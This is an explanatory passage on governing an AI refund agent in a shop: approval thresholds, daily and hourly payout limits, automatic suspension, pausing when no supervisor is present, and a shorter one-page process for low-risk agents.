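A customer reports that a $340 coat never arrived. The agent finds the order but no delivery record, and prepares a refund. Because the amount is above the agent's limit, the payment system won't release the refund until the team leader approves it from her own login. An "approved" message from another agent has no effect. The team leader sees that the customer received an $85 refund last week for a different parcel to the same address. This could be a coincidence, so she phones the courier, learns that a neighbour signed for the coat, and rejects the claim. The customer gets a message only after the team leader has decided.

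One Friday, the courier loses its delivery records for the previous day. Word spreads online that the shop refunds missing parcels at once, and by mid-afternoon 900 customers have made claims averaging $40. The agent checks for a missing delivery record, so every claim passes. Without a daily limit, it would pay out $36,000, well above the executives' weekly limit. The payment system enforces the daily limit by suspending the agent before its payments exceed $2,500.

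More than 800 claims are waiting. At three minutes each, they would take the supervisor more than 40 hours, so she can't clear them through individual approvals and shouldn't try. She calls the owner, who tells customers to expect a delay and asks the courier to restore the records. The suspension must not end automatically when the daily limit resets, or the agent could pay out another $2,500 soon after a supervisor signs in on Saturday morning. The owner restarts the agent after the risk department has seen the cases.

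The role definition also lacked an hourly limit on refunds. A limit of 15 small refunds an hour, three times the usual rate, would have stopped the agent after about $600. CoSAI's example rules call for a halt within about ten seconds of a safety violation, on the authority of an "incident commander". No person can reliably react that fast, so software has to apply such limits. The shop's supervisor doesn't need anyone's permission to stop the agent sooner.

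On Saturday at 8 a.m. the team leader who supervises the agent is ill and does not sign in. The agent stopped paying and refusing claims when her colleague signed out on Friday night, and it does not start again without a supervisor. It can still read claims and prepare decisions. At 8.15 the system alerts the deputy, who signs in from home, and payments resume. If the deputy is ill too, customers get a message that a person will decide on Monday.

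By then about 120 small refunds are waiting, along with 120 larger ones that will take six hours to review. The shop might reasonably decide that this backlog is worse than the risk of letting small refunds continue unsupervised at weekends, since the daily limit caps the loss at $2,500. The finance director and the head of risk should make that choice in advance and write it into the agent's role, so that it isn't made by default when the supervisor falls ill on a Saturday morning. Signing in proves only that the supervisor is there, so the shop still needs the checks on how carefully she reviews.

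### A shorter version for low-risk agents

The full process, with its eight steps and four jobs, is too much for an agent that books meeting rooms. If it takes 40 hours of staff time per agent, a company with 300 agents would spend 12,000 hours on it, or more than six people's work for a year. Employees who face such delays will probably build agents without telling anyone, and the company will have less control than if it had required fewer steps. Buiting also found that the roles and procedures such a system relies on are often only partly in place.

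The company can use a short version for any agent that spends no money, contacts nobody outside, reads no sensitive or untrusted data, makes no decisions about people and takes only actions that someone can easily undo. It fits on one page:

- what the agent is for
- who owns and supervises it, usually the same person
- what it can access
- what it may not do
- how to stop it, with the date on which the owner last tried
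- when its login expires
- which changes would require the full version

If this takes an hour, and 280 of the 300 agents qualify, the total falls to 1,080 hours. CoSAI makes a similar concession for agents that act only when a person starts each action. It asks for little more than ordinary logs and a list of permitted tools, and does not ask for tests of the override.

The five conditions are facts that a reviewer can check, which is safer than asking a team whether its own agent is "low-risk". The agent that reads complaint records fails the test, even though it cannot change anything, because complaints are both sensitive and untrusted data. The room-booking agent passes, but if someone later connects it to a catering firm to order lunch, it will be able to spend money and contact outsiders, so its login should stop working until the full version is complete.
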